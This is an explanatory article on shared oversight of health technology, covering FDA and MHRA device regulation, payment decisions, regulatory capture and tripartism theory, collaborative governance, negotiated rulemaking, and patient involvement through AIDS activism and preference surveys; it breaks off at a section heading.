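# Joint Oversight of Health Technology by Universities, Health Systems, Patient Groups and Regulators

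## Who oversees health technology, and what joint oversight means

Health technology is any drug, device, test, procedure or software that people use to prevent, diagnose or treat illness. A regulator, a public body with legal power over what companies may sell and on what terms, decides whether a new product may reach the market. This is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the United Kingdom. Other bodies also judge the product, including research ethics boards, insurers, hospitals, professional societies (membership bodies for clinicians in one specialty, such as cardiology or radiology) and patient organisations, which speak for people with a condition or for patients in general.

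These bodies usually act one after another, each on its own question. In joint oversight, a regulator and at least one other kind of body, such as a university, health system, professional society or patient group, share the work of evaluating technology or setting standards for it. Following one product through the usual sequence helps show what work there is to share.

### One product, from first data to routine use

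Developers of software that reads CT scans and moves the urgent ones to the top of a radiologist's list, for example, need patients' old scans to train it. An ethics board decides whether researchers may use the records and whether they must ask the patients first. In the United States, this is an institutional review board at a university or hospital. The board of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center approved the release of MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection of chest X-rays, and waived consent, according to *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*.

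Ethics review can become stricter as software gets closer to patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* describes a three-stage scheme that several academic medical centres have adopted. In the first stage, researchers use only old, anonymised records, and their work may not affect anyone's treatment. The ethics board checks that the records really are anonymous, that the data are secure, and that the team has a plan for incidental findings, such as a tumour in a training image. Later stages need a new application or an amendment. In the UK, it is unclear when work on AI counts as research, and the Health Research Authority's *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) asked for more clarity on this.

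The FDA regulates devices in three classes, according to risk (Ho, 2023, *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*). Gauze and toothbrushes are in Class I and generally need to meet only the baseline rules for all devices. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Class III covers pacemakers and other products that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and their makers must apply for premarket approval, the most demanding route.

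Most medical AI is in Class II, and nearly all of it reaches the market through a route called 510(k). The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, generally without a new clinical trial. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo (the route for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on sale) and 21 through premarket approval. A hospital that buys a cleared CT tool therefore usually knows that the FDA found it comparable to an older product, but it can't tell from the clearance whether patients fared better.

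Approval to sell a health technology does not guarantee that a health system will pay for it. In many countries, health technology assessment (HTA) informs the payment decision by reviewing the technology's benefits, harms and often costs. England's HTA body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In *Regulatory, health technology assessment and company interactions*, Wang, McAuslane and colleagues (2023) contrast how regulators and HTA agencies approach medicines. Regulators judge quality, safety and efficacy and look for ways to authorise products faster, while HTA agencies must make recommendations that fit a limited budget. A company therefore has to produce evidence that satisfies both.

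In the United States, much of the decision falls to payers, above all Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people run by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). Aidoc makes a tool that flags a broad set of urgent findings on CT scans of the body. By the company's account in *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), the FDA gave the tool "breakthrough" status in September 2025 and later cleared it, and CMS then approved an extra payment for eligible hospital inpatients for three years from October 2026. Software that helps radiologists find lung nodules has had less success with CMS. *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026) quotes the physician Lauren Nicola's explanation that a separate payment might duplicate billing codes that already cover nodule detection.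 *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there is still no standard route to payment for medical AI. One effect is that hospitals have put administrative AI first, because its financial return is more reliable.

Hospitals make their own judgements about AI tools. At one large UK teaching hospital, the radiology department's AI board includes radiologists, radiographers, scientists, emergency and acute-care doctors, academic experts in image analysis, managers, and IT and governance staff. It meets monthly and works with a separate patient and public body, according to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*. Such a committee can choose tools and check that their intended use suits the local setting, but it often has little information about them. When the FDA updated its list of AI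 devices one July, it published summaries but left out most of what applicants had submitted, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2024) reports that participants in a 2024 workshop linked the slow uptake of cleared devices to this shortage of information for buyers.

An accreditor may also assess the hospital. Accreditation and certification are formal findings, made by a body other than a regulator, that an organisation or product meets a published standard. Some schemes now cover how hospitals manage AI.

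Post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product's safety and performance, begins once the tool is in daily use. Software is harder to monitor than a metal hip because the maker can change it after the sale. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* notes that evidence for one version of a model does not automatically hold for a modified one. The FDA addresses this through the predetermined change control plan, covered in guidance it finalised in 2025, in which a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will validate them and what their effects might be. Much of the remaining checking falls to each hospital. *From scanner to scalpel* describes a gap between a product's authorisation and a clinic's readiness to use it, and reports that many health systems leave decisions about validation and safety to individual organisations.

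### What each party knows

If one body held all the relevant knowledge, there would be little reason to share the work. None does.

Universities have statisticians and clinical trial specialists who know how to design a fair comparison, how large a study has to be, and how a tool that scores well on its training data can fail on new patients. But universities rarely control the wards where a tool will be used or the decision to buy it.

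Health systems hold the data and run the workflows in which health technology is used. A hospital can see whether an alert reaches a doctor in time and whether anyone acts on it, which no manufacturer's test file records. This matters more for AI than for many other products. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare concluded that AI products may perform differently from one setting to another and depend on the data, staff and organisation around them. But one hospital sees only its own patients, and it may take results from dozens of hospitals to distinguish a rare fault from chance.

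Patients know which benefits and harms matter. A study of scan-reading software may count the abnormalities it finds, while a patient may care as much about a needless biopsy or a three-week wait for a second scan. Yet many participants at the Stanford workshop observed that patients rarely take part in developing, deploying or regulating the AI applications they use. Even so, Trowman, Migliore and Ollendorf (2023), in *Health technology assessment 2025 and beyond*, report that overlapping requests from regulators, companies and HTA bodies stretch patients' capacity to contribute.

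Regulators have the legal power to demand a manufacturer's confidential test results, refuse a product and order it off the market. A professional society can publish a standard for CT software but cannot make a company meet it.

When the parties combine these assets, their own interests can also influence oversight. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public.

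### Degrees of sharing

Consultation is the lightest form of shared oversight, because the regulator asks for views but still makes the decision. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (software that produces text or images) and invited comment on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. By Mesko's count, the FDA had not yet authorised any such device, so respondents could comment before its practice was established.

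An advisory seat gives outsiders a continuing place in the discussion. The MHRA set up the UK commission in September 2025 to recommend a new framework for AI in health care. The commission was an expert body without statutory powers, so it could not decide on the framework itself. Clinicians, AI specialists and regulators sat on it, and a professional society was involved, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*.

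In joint production of evidence, the parties generate the data together. Under TEMPO, a pilot that the FDA planned with CMS, the agency would waive some of its usual requirements for selected digital devices while health care organisations used them to treat chronic conditions. The purpose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA unveil a digital health pilot for chronic conditions*, is to learn how the devices perform in real settings. The UK regulator's sandbox for medical AI is similar. The payers' version is coverage with evidence development, in which they agree to pay for a technology on condition that someone collects data on its results. In June 2026 CMS proposed to cover aortic valve replacement through a catheter for people with severe narrowing of the valve but no symptoms, provided they enrol in a CMS-approved study (Kelly, 2026, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion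 for TAVR*).

In joint standard-setting, the parties agree on what counts as good evidence before anyone collects it. A core outcome set, for example, is an agreed minimum list of results that every trial in one condition should measure and report. Trowman and colleagues count a set as properly developed only if clinicians and patients helped to choose the outcomes. A set becomes part of joint oversight when a regulator takes part in developing it or adopts it. The International Council for Harmonisation has also written common technical guidelines for medicines since the 1990s, but regulators there work mainly with drug companies, so it falls outside the definition of joint oversight used here.

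On paper, delegation shares the most authority, because another body makes the decision under the regulator's rules. In US ethics review, for example, the federal government wrote the Common Rule on research with human subjects, and institutions' own boards apply it. *First-Day Glycemic Exposure and 28-Day Mortality in the ICU*, a study of blood sugar in intensive care that drew on records from 14 institutions, reports that boards at Emory, Florida, Mass General Brigham and Pittsburgh each waived approval and consent because the records carried no identities. Local boards know their own institutions, but in this case several of them reviewed the same question.

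A body's formal share of authority is a poor guide to its influence. An ethics board with full authority over one dataset may change very little. The UK commission had only an advisory role, but it published its report on 10 September 2026 and the government had accepted its recommendations by 6 October, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026).

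### Process, decision and outcome evidence

There are three kinds of evidence that a joint oversight arrangement works. Process evidence shows that participants valued the arrangement. Decision evidence shows that it changed a decision, for example by leading a regulator to add a warning or a hospital to reject a product. Outcome evidence shows that it changed patients' health or safety.

Process evidence is the easiest to collect. In February 2021, Wang and colleagues surveyed regulators, HTA agencies and drug companies about their dealings with one another. Seven of 17 regulators, seven of 15 HTA agencies and nine of 19 companies replied. Respondents described benefits such as less duplicated work. But six of the nine companies said that they measured success "subjectively", with only a partial set of indicators, and the other three had no indicators. The sample was small, and the organisations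 that replied may well have been the ones that liked such contacts. At a workshop the following month, participants proposed four better measures, though none is a direct measure of health: speed of access, correctness of decisions, relevance of the evidence to patients, and equity of access.

Decision evidence is harder to get, partly because the decisions are often secret. For example, HTA bodies and regulators advise companies on how to design their trials. Trowman and colleagues report that this advice appears valuable, but that nobody knows how large its effect is because the exchanges are confidential. The UK government's acceptance of its commission's report is public, but it seems to be weak decision evidence, because the government may not implement what it accepted and the MHRA might have reached similar conclusions unaided.

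Outcome evidence is scarce even for the products. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and studies of three had measured outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Lunde blames financial incentives, the practice of clearing devices by comparison with older ones, and the logistics of running trials at many hospitals.

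*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard practice of two readers per scan. It counted interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 cancers. This was enough to show that the AI-supported method was no worse by the trial's standard. An oversight arrangement affects patients only through the products and practices it changes, so its effect would probably be smaller still and would take even more people to detect.

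Comparison groups are also scarce. The trial could randomly assign women to one kind of screening or the other, but a country generally has one device regulator, and when that regulator changes its methods, it changes them for every hospital at once. The comparisons that do exist are usually between hospitals that chose an arrangement and hospitals that did not. A hospital that sets up an AI board probably already had more specialists, better records and more money, any of which could explain better results. Bettelheim notes that it is still unclear whether rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients have the staff and capital to adopt AI tools at all.

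Policies and software also change at the same time. Between August and November 2026, the FDA opened its consultation on generative AI, Medicare began paying extra for Aidoc's CT tool and recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule, and CMS issued a plan to pay for AI according to its results. If American hospitals miss fewer urgent findings on CT scans in 2027, a researcher will have to separate the effects of these four changes and of any new software versions the hospitals have installed since.

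## Why sharing oversight could help or hinder

Because direct comparisons are scarce, the case for shared oversight rests largely on theory and on experience outside medicine, especially in pollution control and workplace safety. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in detail for bringing a third party into regulation. They begin by asking how good relations between a regulator and a firm can harm the public.

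### How a firm captures a regulator

In their example, borrowed from John Scholz, an agency wants a company to remove sulphur from its emissions. The company can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The agency can overlook technical breaches while the company cuts pollution, or enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows the sulphur removed each year and what the company pays.

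| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Both sides prefer 100 tons at $2 million to 75 tons at $3 million. But whatever the other side does, the company saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict. If they deal with each other only once, they end up in the bottom right corner. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

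Cooperation can last when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Under a strategy known as tit-for-tat, each side starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Suppose a company that evades saves $1 million this year but then pays $1 million more in every year of strict enforcement that follows. Cooperation then lasts if each side values next year's result at least half as much as this year's.

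The conditions that help cooperation also help corruption and capture. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky, found that agencies prosecuted less when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired inspectors from that industry. The lower rate of prosecution could reflect healthy trust or capture. Agencies traditionally guard against capture by rotating their inspectors and narrowing their discretion, but this also loses much of what makes cooperation productive. A device regulator has the same problem, because reviewers who have dealt with the same pacemaker manufacturers for years know the products best but have also had the most time to adopt the manufacturers' point of view.

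Ayres and Braithwaite model regulatory capture as a change in what the regulator cares about:

captured payoff = α × company's payoff + (1 − α) × public's payoff

When α is 0, the regulator considers only the public benefit, and when α is 1, it wants what the company wants. Suppose removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public. Getting strict with an evading company then gains the public $1 million and costs the company $2 million. The regulator will get strict only if (1 − α) × 1 is greater than α × 2, so α must be below one third. If α is higher, the company can evade the rules without the regulator acting against it.

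But a little sympathy for the company can be useful. A regulator that ignores compliance costs may punish a company that is already cooperating, and drive it back to evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore use "capture" more broadly than usual, and call it "efficient" when it moves both sides from confrontation to cooperation. In the sulphur example, however, the regulator stops harassing cooperative companies at the same level of α, one third, at which it stops punishing cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional norms can prevent the harassment without ending the punishment, because colleagues would disapprove both of hounding a cooperative company and of tolerating a dishonest one.

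### Adding a third party

Their main remedy is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute. The group can have interests of its own. In workplace safety, for example, it would be a trade union, whose elected representatives would accompany inspectors, receive their reports and take enforcement action if the inspectors did not. Most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines.

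A patient organisation with equivalent rights could see a device maker's confidential test results, take part when the regulator negotiated a new warning, and go to court if the regulator ignored a breach. The consultations and advisory seats common in health care fall well short of this.

Tripartism makes capture more expensive, because a company that wants to evade the rules must win over the regulator and every group with the power to enforce them. Suppose capturing any one body costs $800,000 a year, and evasion saves the company $1 million a year compared with cooperation. Capturing the regulator alone would be worthwhile, but capturing the regulator and one empowered group would cost $1.6 million, which is more than the company would save. Some activists may also be impossible to win over at any price.

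This calculation assumes that the company has no existing influence over any of the bodies, but a patient group, for example, may already depend on drug or device makers for funding. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that the third party can be captured, and reply that its position must be open to challenge. They borrow the idea from economics, where a company with few competitors may still keep its prices low for fear of attracting new ones. Similarly, a group's representatives have reason to stay honest if members can vote them out or a rival group can take their seat. For this to work, information about regulatory deals must reach all the members. The same requirement applies to expert bodies, such as the medical AI coalition that critics accused of acting as a regulator.

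Few members would read such information, but Ayres and Braithwaite think a few are enough. At the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which one of them had led, some constituents read the reports of the federation's committee representatives and occasionally forced a representative out. This is an anecdote from a large federation, and the leaders of the only patient organisation for a rare disease would probably be harder to challenge.

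The third party may also be too combative. A campaigning group that raises money through conflict has reason to attack companies that are cooperating. Scholz found some evidence of this in a study of 34 US states, where workplace safety enforcement was less effective when workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also argue that exclusion makes groups combative. In the sulphur game, a group that cannot tell whether the company is complying will always want strict enforcement, because this removes 25 more tons whether or not the company complies. A group with no real influence may settle for symbolic victories, since it has nothing else to show its members. Ayres and Braithwaite point to the powerful union federations of Australia and Sweden, which usually preferred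 negotiation to confrontation.

Two national examples are weak support, and Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their proposals, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that giving these groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite also designed tripartism for enforcing existing rules, and accept that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. Much joint oversight in health care involves setting standards or judging new products, which usually includes more parties.

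### When the parties manage to work together

In *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, Ansell and Gash (2008) reviewed 137 cases in which public agencies brought outside parties into formal decision-making that aimed at consensus. They excluded mere consultation and included advisory committees only if the committees' advice was closely linked to the decision. They used the cases to build a model of what helps or prevents collaboration.

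Ansell and Gash begin with the balance of power and resources between the parties, their reasons for taking part, and their history with one another. Some groups lack the staff, time or technical knowledge to take part on equal terms, and Ansell and Gash conclude that collaboration then needs a deliberate effort to strengthen them. Patient organisations, already stretched by overlapping requests, often face this difficulty. History matters less than one might expect, because opponents can work together if deadlock harms them both, and groups on good terms may not bother if each can get what it wants alone.

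Parties also lose interest in a forum when they can do better in court or by lobbying legislators. Ansell and Gash therefore favour making the forum the only place where the decision can be made, or at least persuading courts and politicians to respect its results. This is in tension with tripartism, under which the third party keeps its right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite think that nobody will take a weak group seriously in negotiations without that right. Both views may be correct. The threat of a lawsuit can bring a reluctant company into negotiations, as some of Ansell and Gash's cases suggest, but a group that expects to win in court has little reason to keep negotiating.

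Institutional design covers who may take part and under what rules. Ansell and Gash recommend broad membership, clear ground rules and a transparent process. They found less agreement about whether every decision should require consensus. A consensus rule can protect minority views and encourage cooperation, but it can also produce weak compromises or stalemate. Some forums start with consensus and switch to another procedure if they cannot agree.

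Leadership matters most when the other conditions are poor. If the parties distrust each other but have similar power, a neutral mediator may be enough. If power is unequal or some parties have little reason to attend, Ansell and Gash expect better results when the leader is a participant whom the others already respect. One person will find it hard to both mediate and help the weaker side, because a leader who helps one side may stop looking neutral.

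The model centres on a cycle. The parties talk face to face, begin to trust one another, commit to the process and agree on what the problem is. This helps them achieve small wins, such as a jointly established set of facts, which build more trust. Ansell and Gash conclude that policymakers should probably not start such a process where there is a history of antagonism and neither time to build trust nor a prospect of early wins.

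Ansell and Gash treat trust between the parties as progress, but it worries Ayres and Braithwaite. A committee of regulators, hospital doctors and device makers that has met every month for five years may work smoothly because its members understand the evidence better, or because nobody wants to embarrass a colleague. We can't tell from Ansell and Gash's cases which is more common, because very few of the studies evaluated outcomes. Most assessed whether the parties negotiated in good faith, reached consensus or liked the process. Most were also studies of single cases, and the sample leans towards the United States and disputes over natural resources. Ansell and Gash had planned a statistical analysis, but gave it up because the studies used different terms and left out too much data. Their model, which rests on evidence about process, is therefore a guide to whether a regulator, a hospital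 and a patient group are likely to cooperate.

Ansell later helped design Utrecht University's *Collaborative Governance Case Database*, where researchers share their case studies. The database should make cases easier to compare with one another, but it does not provide the missing comparison with ordinary regulation.

### Overlap, shared evidence and vetoes

Even when the parties cooperate well, the value of another reviewer depends on what it examines and whether its consent is needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator, a university laboratory and a hospital review the same CT software, and that each catches 60% of serious defects. Each reviewer alone misses 40%. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same defect only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

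Now suppose that half the time all three reviewers rely on the same evidence, such as the manufacturer's test file. They then succeed or fail together, and miss 40% of defects. Their overall miss rate is the average of 6.4% and 40%, or 23.2%. Adding a fourth reviewer who also used the shared evidence half the time would reduce this only to 21.3%, and no number of such reviewers could bring it below 20%. If the three reviewers relied on shared evidence only a quarter of the time, they would miss 14.8%. A hospital that tests the software on its own scans may therefore contribute more than another committee that reads the manufacturer's file.

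Extra reviewers also cause delay if each has a veto. If each of three bodies has an 80% chance of consenting within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all three do so is 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Adding a fourth body would lower it to 41%. With three bodies, the chance that all have consented after two years is 88.5%, if those that did not consent in the first year have the same 80% chance in the second.

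How much the delay matters depends on the decision. Before a product goes on sale, patients gain from delay if the product is dangerous and lose if it is good. Delay in withdrawing a faulty implant exposes more people to it every month. Letting any one of the bodies raise an alarm, without requiring all of them to approve, can provide more of the benefit of overlap with less delay. But it also produces more false alarms. If each body wrongly objects to 10% of sound products, at least one of three independent bodies will object to 27.1% of them. An objection should therefore probably trigger a quick investigation rather than an automatic ban.

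### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

US federal agencies have tested joint rule-writing most directly. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to agree on a draft rule. Agreement must be unanimous unless the members unanimously choose a looser standard. The agency then usually publishes the draft for public comment, as it does with other rules. Congress endorsed the method in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Supporters expected it to produce rules faster and lead to fewer lawsuits.

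Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both predictions. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations, of which 35 had led to completed rules, 13 had been abandoned and 19 were pending. The completed rules took 835 days on average, ranging from 179 days for drawbridges over the Chicago River to 2,528 for the protection of farmworkers from pesticides. None of these rules dealt with the approval or monitoring of drugs or medical devices. The FDA had decided against negotiating its food labelling rules because legal deadlines made it impractical.

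Coglianese compared negotiated and ordinary rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had completed 12 of the 35 negotiated rules. Those 12 took an average of 1,013 days. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found an average of 1,108 days for the agency's more substantial rules. The apparent saving of three months is doubtful, because Coglianese started counting when the agency announced a negotiation, while Kerwin and Furlong used internal files that also covered earlier preparation. For four rules that both studies measured, his method gave a figure about four months shorter. When he added three unfinished EPA negotiations, as if they had ended in December 1996, the average rose to 1,129 days. Negotiation also took more concentrated staff time.

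More surprisingly, negotiated rules were challenged in court more often than EPA rules in general. Six of the 12 negotiated rules faced a legal challenge, compared with 26% of EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991 and 35% of significant rules issued under the main air pollution and hazardous waste laws from 1980 to 1991. Officials and scholars had often repeated a much higher figure of 80% for EPA rules, which Coglianese traced to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency. He found no analysis behind it.

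This is good evidence that negotiation did not come close to eliminating lawsuits, but weak evidence that it caused more of them. If negotiation had no effect and each rule had a 35% chance of attracting a lawsuit, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about one time in five. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate and might have picked unusual ones, although Coglianese argued that any such bias would have made negotiation look better than it was.

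Two of the cases show how a consensus can fail. An asbestos industry association signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then challenged the final rule. Three chemical industry associations that were not among the negotiators challenged a rule on wood furniture coatings because the negotiators had listed extra chemicals as potential concerns. Not every lawsuit is a serious setback, however, since many were settled and appeal judges ruled on only two of the six challenged rules.

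Philip Harter, a leading advocate of negotiated rulemaking, called the findings on time "meaningless". He argued that counting from published notices made negotiations look longer than they were, because some agencies had published proposals before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from the announcement of the negotiation. He accepted Harter's point that new legislation had delayed one of the 12 rules, but noted that this happens to ordinary rules too. Harter later argued that negotiation produced better rules, but Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* also notes doubts about whether the method saves time or prevents lawsuits.

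Laura Langbein and Kerwin first conducted 101 interviews with participants in eight EPA negotiations. Of those interviewed, 78% said that the benefits of taking part had exceeded the costs, though environmental groups were less satisfied than others. They then interviewed about 50 people who had taken part in six ordinary rulemakings. Coglianese reported early results in which 85% of participants in negotiations and 76% of those in ordinary rulemaking said that the benefits at least equalled the costs. The difference in the net value they saw was not statistically significant. People who devote months to either process may be inclined to think it worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein later argued in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that negotiation makes rules seem more legitimate to participants, but they noted that most of the claims in the debate remained largely untested.

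## Patient groups in approval and coverage decisions

The EPA invited companies and citizen groups to join its negotiations, whereas patients first won a place in US drug regulation by protesting. They later gained committee seats, wrote guidance and answered surveys about the risks they would accept.

### AIDS activism and committee seats

In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Many belonged to ACT UP, a campaign group of people with AIDS and their supporters. They wanted faster access to experimental drugs for a disease that was almost always fatal and had only one approved antiviral treatment, AZT.

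Steven Epstein's history of the movement, *Impure Science* (1996), describes how activists learned enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers about trial design. They objected to giving placebos to dying people and to rules that stopped participants from taking other drugs to prevent pneumonia. They also argued that a design patients accepted might produce better data. Some participants who distrusted a trial shared pills with one another, took other treatments in secret, or had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were on placebo. Researchers could learn little from such a trial.

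The rules changed quickly. From 1989, people who could not join a trial of the AIDS drug ddI could get it through a "parallel track" while the trial continued. Activists joined the committees of the government's AIDS trial network. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, such as a blood measurement, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. These changes are fairly good evidence that activism changed decisions, although drug companies and a federal government that favoured deregulation also wanted faster approvals.

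Activists sometimes wanted slower drug approval. In 1993 the Concorde trial found that starting AZT early did not help people live longer, and some activists concluded that fast approval had left patients without the information they needed. The following year the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve the new drug saquinavir until a larger trial had tested it. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995.

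Patients gained a more regular role through seats on committees. A patient representative usually has a vote on the FDA's drug advisory committees but not on its device panels, and the FDA can reject the advice of either. At the European Medicines Agency, patients are full members of several committees, including those for rare-disease medicines and drug safety. The agency's main licensing committee has traditionally had no patient members but has invited patients to particular discussions. NICE's appraisal committees include lay members who take part in decisions, while patient experts nominated by organisations only give evidence and answer questions.

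The FDA also set up a Patient Engagement Advisory Committee for devices. At its first meeting, patients asked companies to make trials less burdensome and to report the results to participants, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*. Industry groups worried about confidentiality and about biasing the trials.

In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from convening committees of outside experts to vote on individual drugs. Fewer meetings would mean fewer chances for patient representatives to vote, and fewer public hearings at which other patients could speak.

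### Guidance written by patients

A patient organisation can have more influence if it helps write the standard before any particular product is under review. The FDA's drug centre encouraged an advocacy group, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, to propose draft guidance on Duchenne muscular dystrophy, according to *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments*. Duchenne is a genetic disease, mainly of boys, that destroys muscle and usually kills in early adulthood. The group submitted its draft in 2014 after consulting families, doctors, academics and companies. The FDA published its own draft in June 2015 and a final version in 2018.

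The speed of the FDA's response suggests that the parents at least influenced its agenda. It is harder to tell how much they changed the content, because the FDA kept control of the text.

Parent Project also worked with researchers on a survey of 119 caregivers. Many would accept serious risks for a treatment that slowed the loss of muscle, even if it did not lengthen their child's life. A survey like this can show how much patients and caregivers differ, which a single representative on a committee cannot do.

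### How a patient preference study works

The first patient-preference evidence to support a US drug licence concerned Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that its makers had withdrawn after some patients developed a dangerous brain infection. Johnson and Zhou (2017), in *Quantifying Patient Preferences for Regulatory Benefit–Risk Assessments*, report that a study of patients' risk tolerance formed part of the application for reapproval in 2006. A few years later, the FDA's device centre commissioned its own study, on weight-loss devices.

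The FDA's researchers used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two imaginary products whose features vary. Most people would struggle to name an acceptable risk of death if asked directly, but choosing between two devices is easier. Researchers can then infer from the pattern of choices how much each feature matters.

A draft of the questionnaire, FDA's *Obesity Survey*, shows how this worked. It was for adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The features were:

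- the type of operation
- the diet the patient would have to follow
- the average weight loss and how long it would last
- the effect on diabetes, blood pressure or cholesterol
- how long side effects would last
- the chance of a side effect that needed hospital treatment
- the chance of dying

In the draft, respondents received an explanation of each feature before answering questions about it. A picture of 100 human figures, with the deaths in colour, showed the chance of dying, and a question then checked that the respondent had understood. Each person then saw eight pairs of devices. In the sample question, Device A led to a 15-pound weight loss that lasted five years, with a month of side effects and a 10% chance of death. Device B led to a 60-pound loss that lasted one year, with a year of side effects and a 1% chance of death. Respondents chose the better device "for people like you"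 and then said whether they would actually get it, since a person may prefer one device but want neither.

The researchers tested the draft in nine face-to-face interviews in North Carolina, according to Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber (2012), in *Pretest Results Memorandum*. In the full study, 540 people completed the survey online. González, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions*, describe how a statistical model turned their choices into preference weights, which measure how strongly people like or dislike each feature. In a common version of this model, each device has a score, and the chance that someone chooses A over B depends on the difference between the two scores:

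chance of choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, people choose A about 73% of the time. The computer finds the weights that best fit people's choices. González and colleagues used a version in which the weights can vary from person to person.

The weights make it possible to trade benefits against risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going without a device scores zero and that every 10 pounds of lasting weight loss adds 0.4 points. The operation, diet and side effects together subtract 0.6, and each percentage point of added risk of death subtracts 0.5. A device that takes off 30 pounds then scores 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 before counting the risk of death. The maximum acceptable risk is the risk that would reduce this score to zero:

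maximum acceptable risk = 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2%

For a more cautious group, each percentage point of risk might subtract 1.5, making their maximum acceptable risk for the same device 0.4%. If the device's risk of death were 0.8%, the first group would want it and the second would not.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the risk of death is 0.2%, the more tolerant group needs to lose at least 17.5 pounds for the device to be worthwhile, and the cautious group 22.5 pounds. A regulator can use these minimums to decide how much weight loss a trial should show. González and colleagues built a spreadsheet that does the calculation for any device with features like those in the survey and reports the statistical uncertainty.

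*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) gives as its main example a risk-tolerant patient who would accept a 0.01% risk of death to lose about 10% of body weight for five years.

The FDA had good reasons to trust the survey. In its 2016 guidance, it noted that the respondents resembled the obese US population and covered the whole range of BMI. Answers also passed tests of internal consistency, including one that checked whether people responded to the size of the risk. But the choices were hypothetical. The sample questions in the draft also used death risks of 1% to 10%, at least 100 times the risk in the published example. If the final survey used similar levels, the result for very small risks depends heavily on how the model interpolates between zero and 1%.

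### How the survey entered an approval

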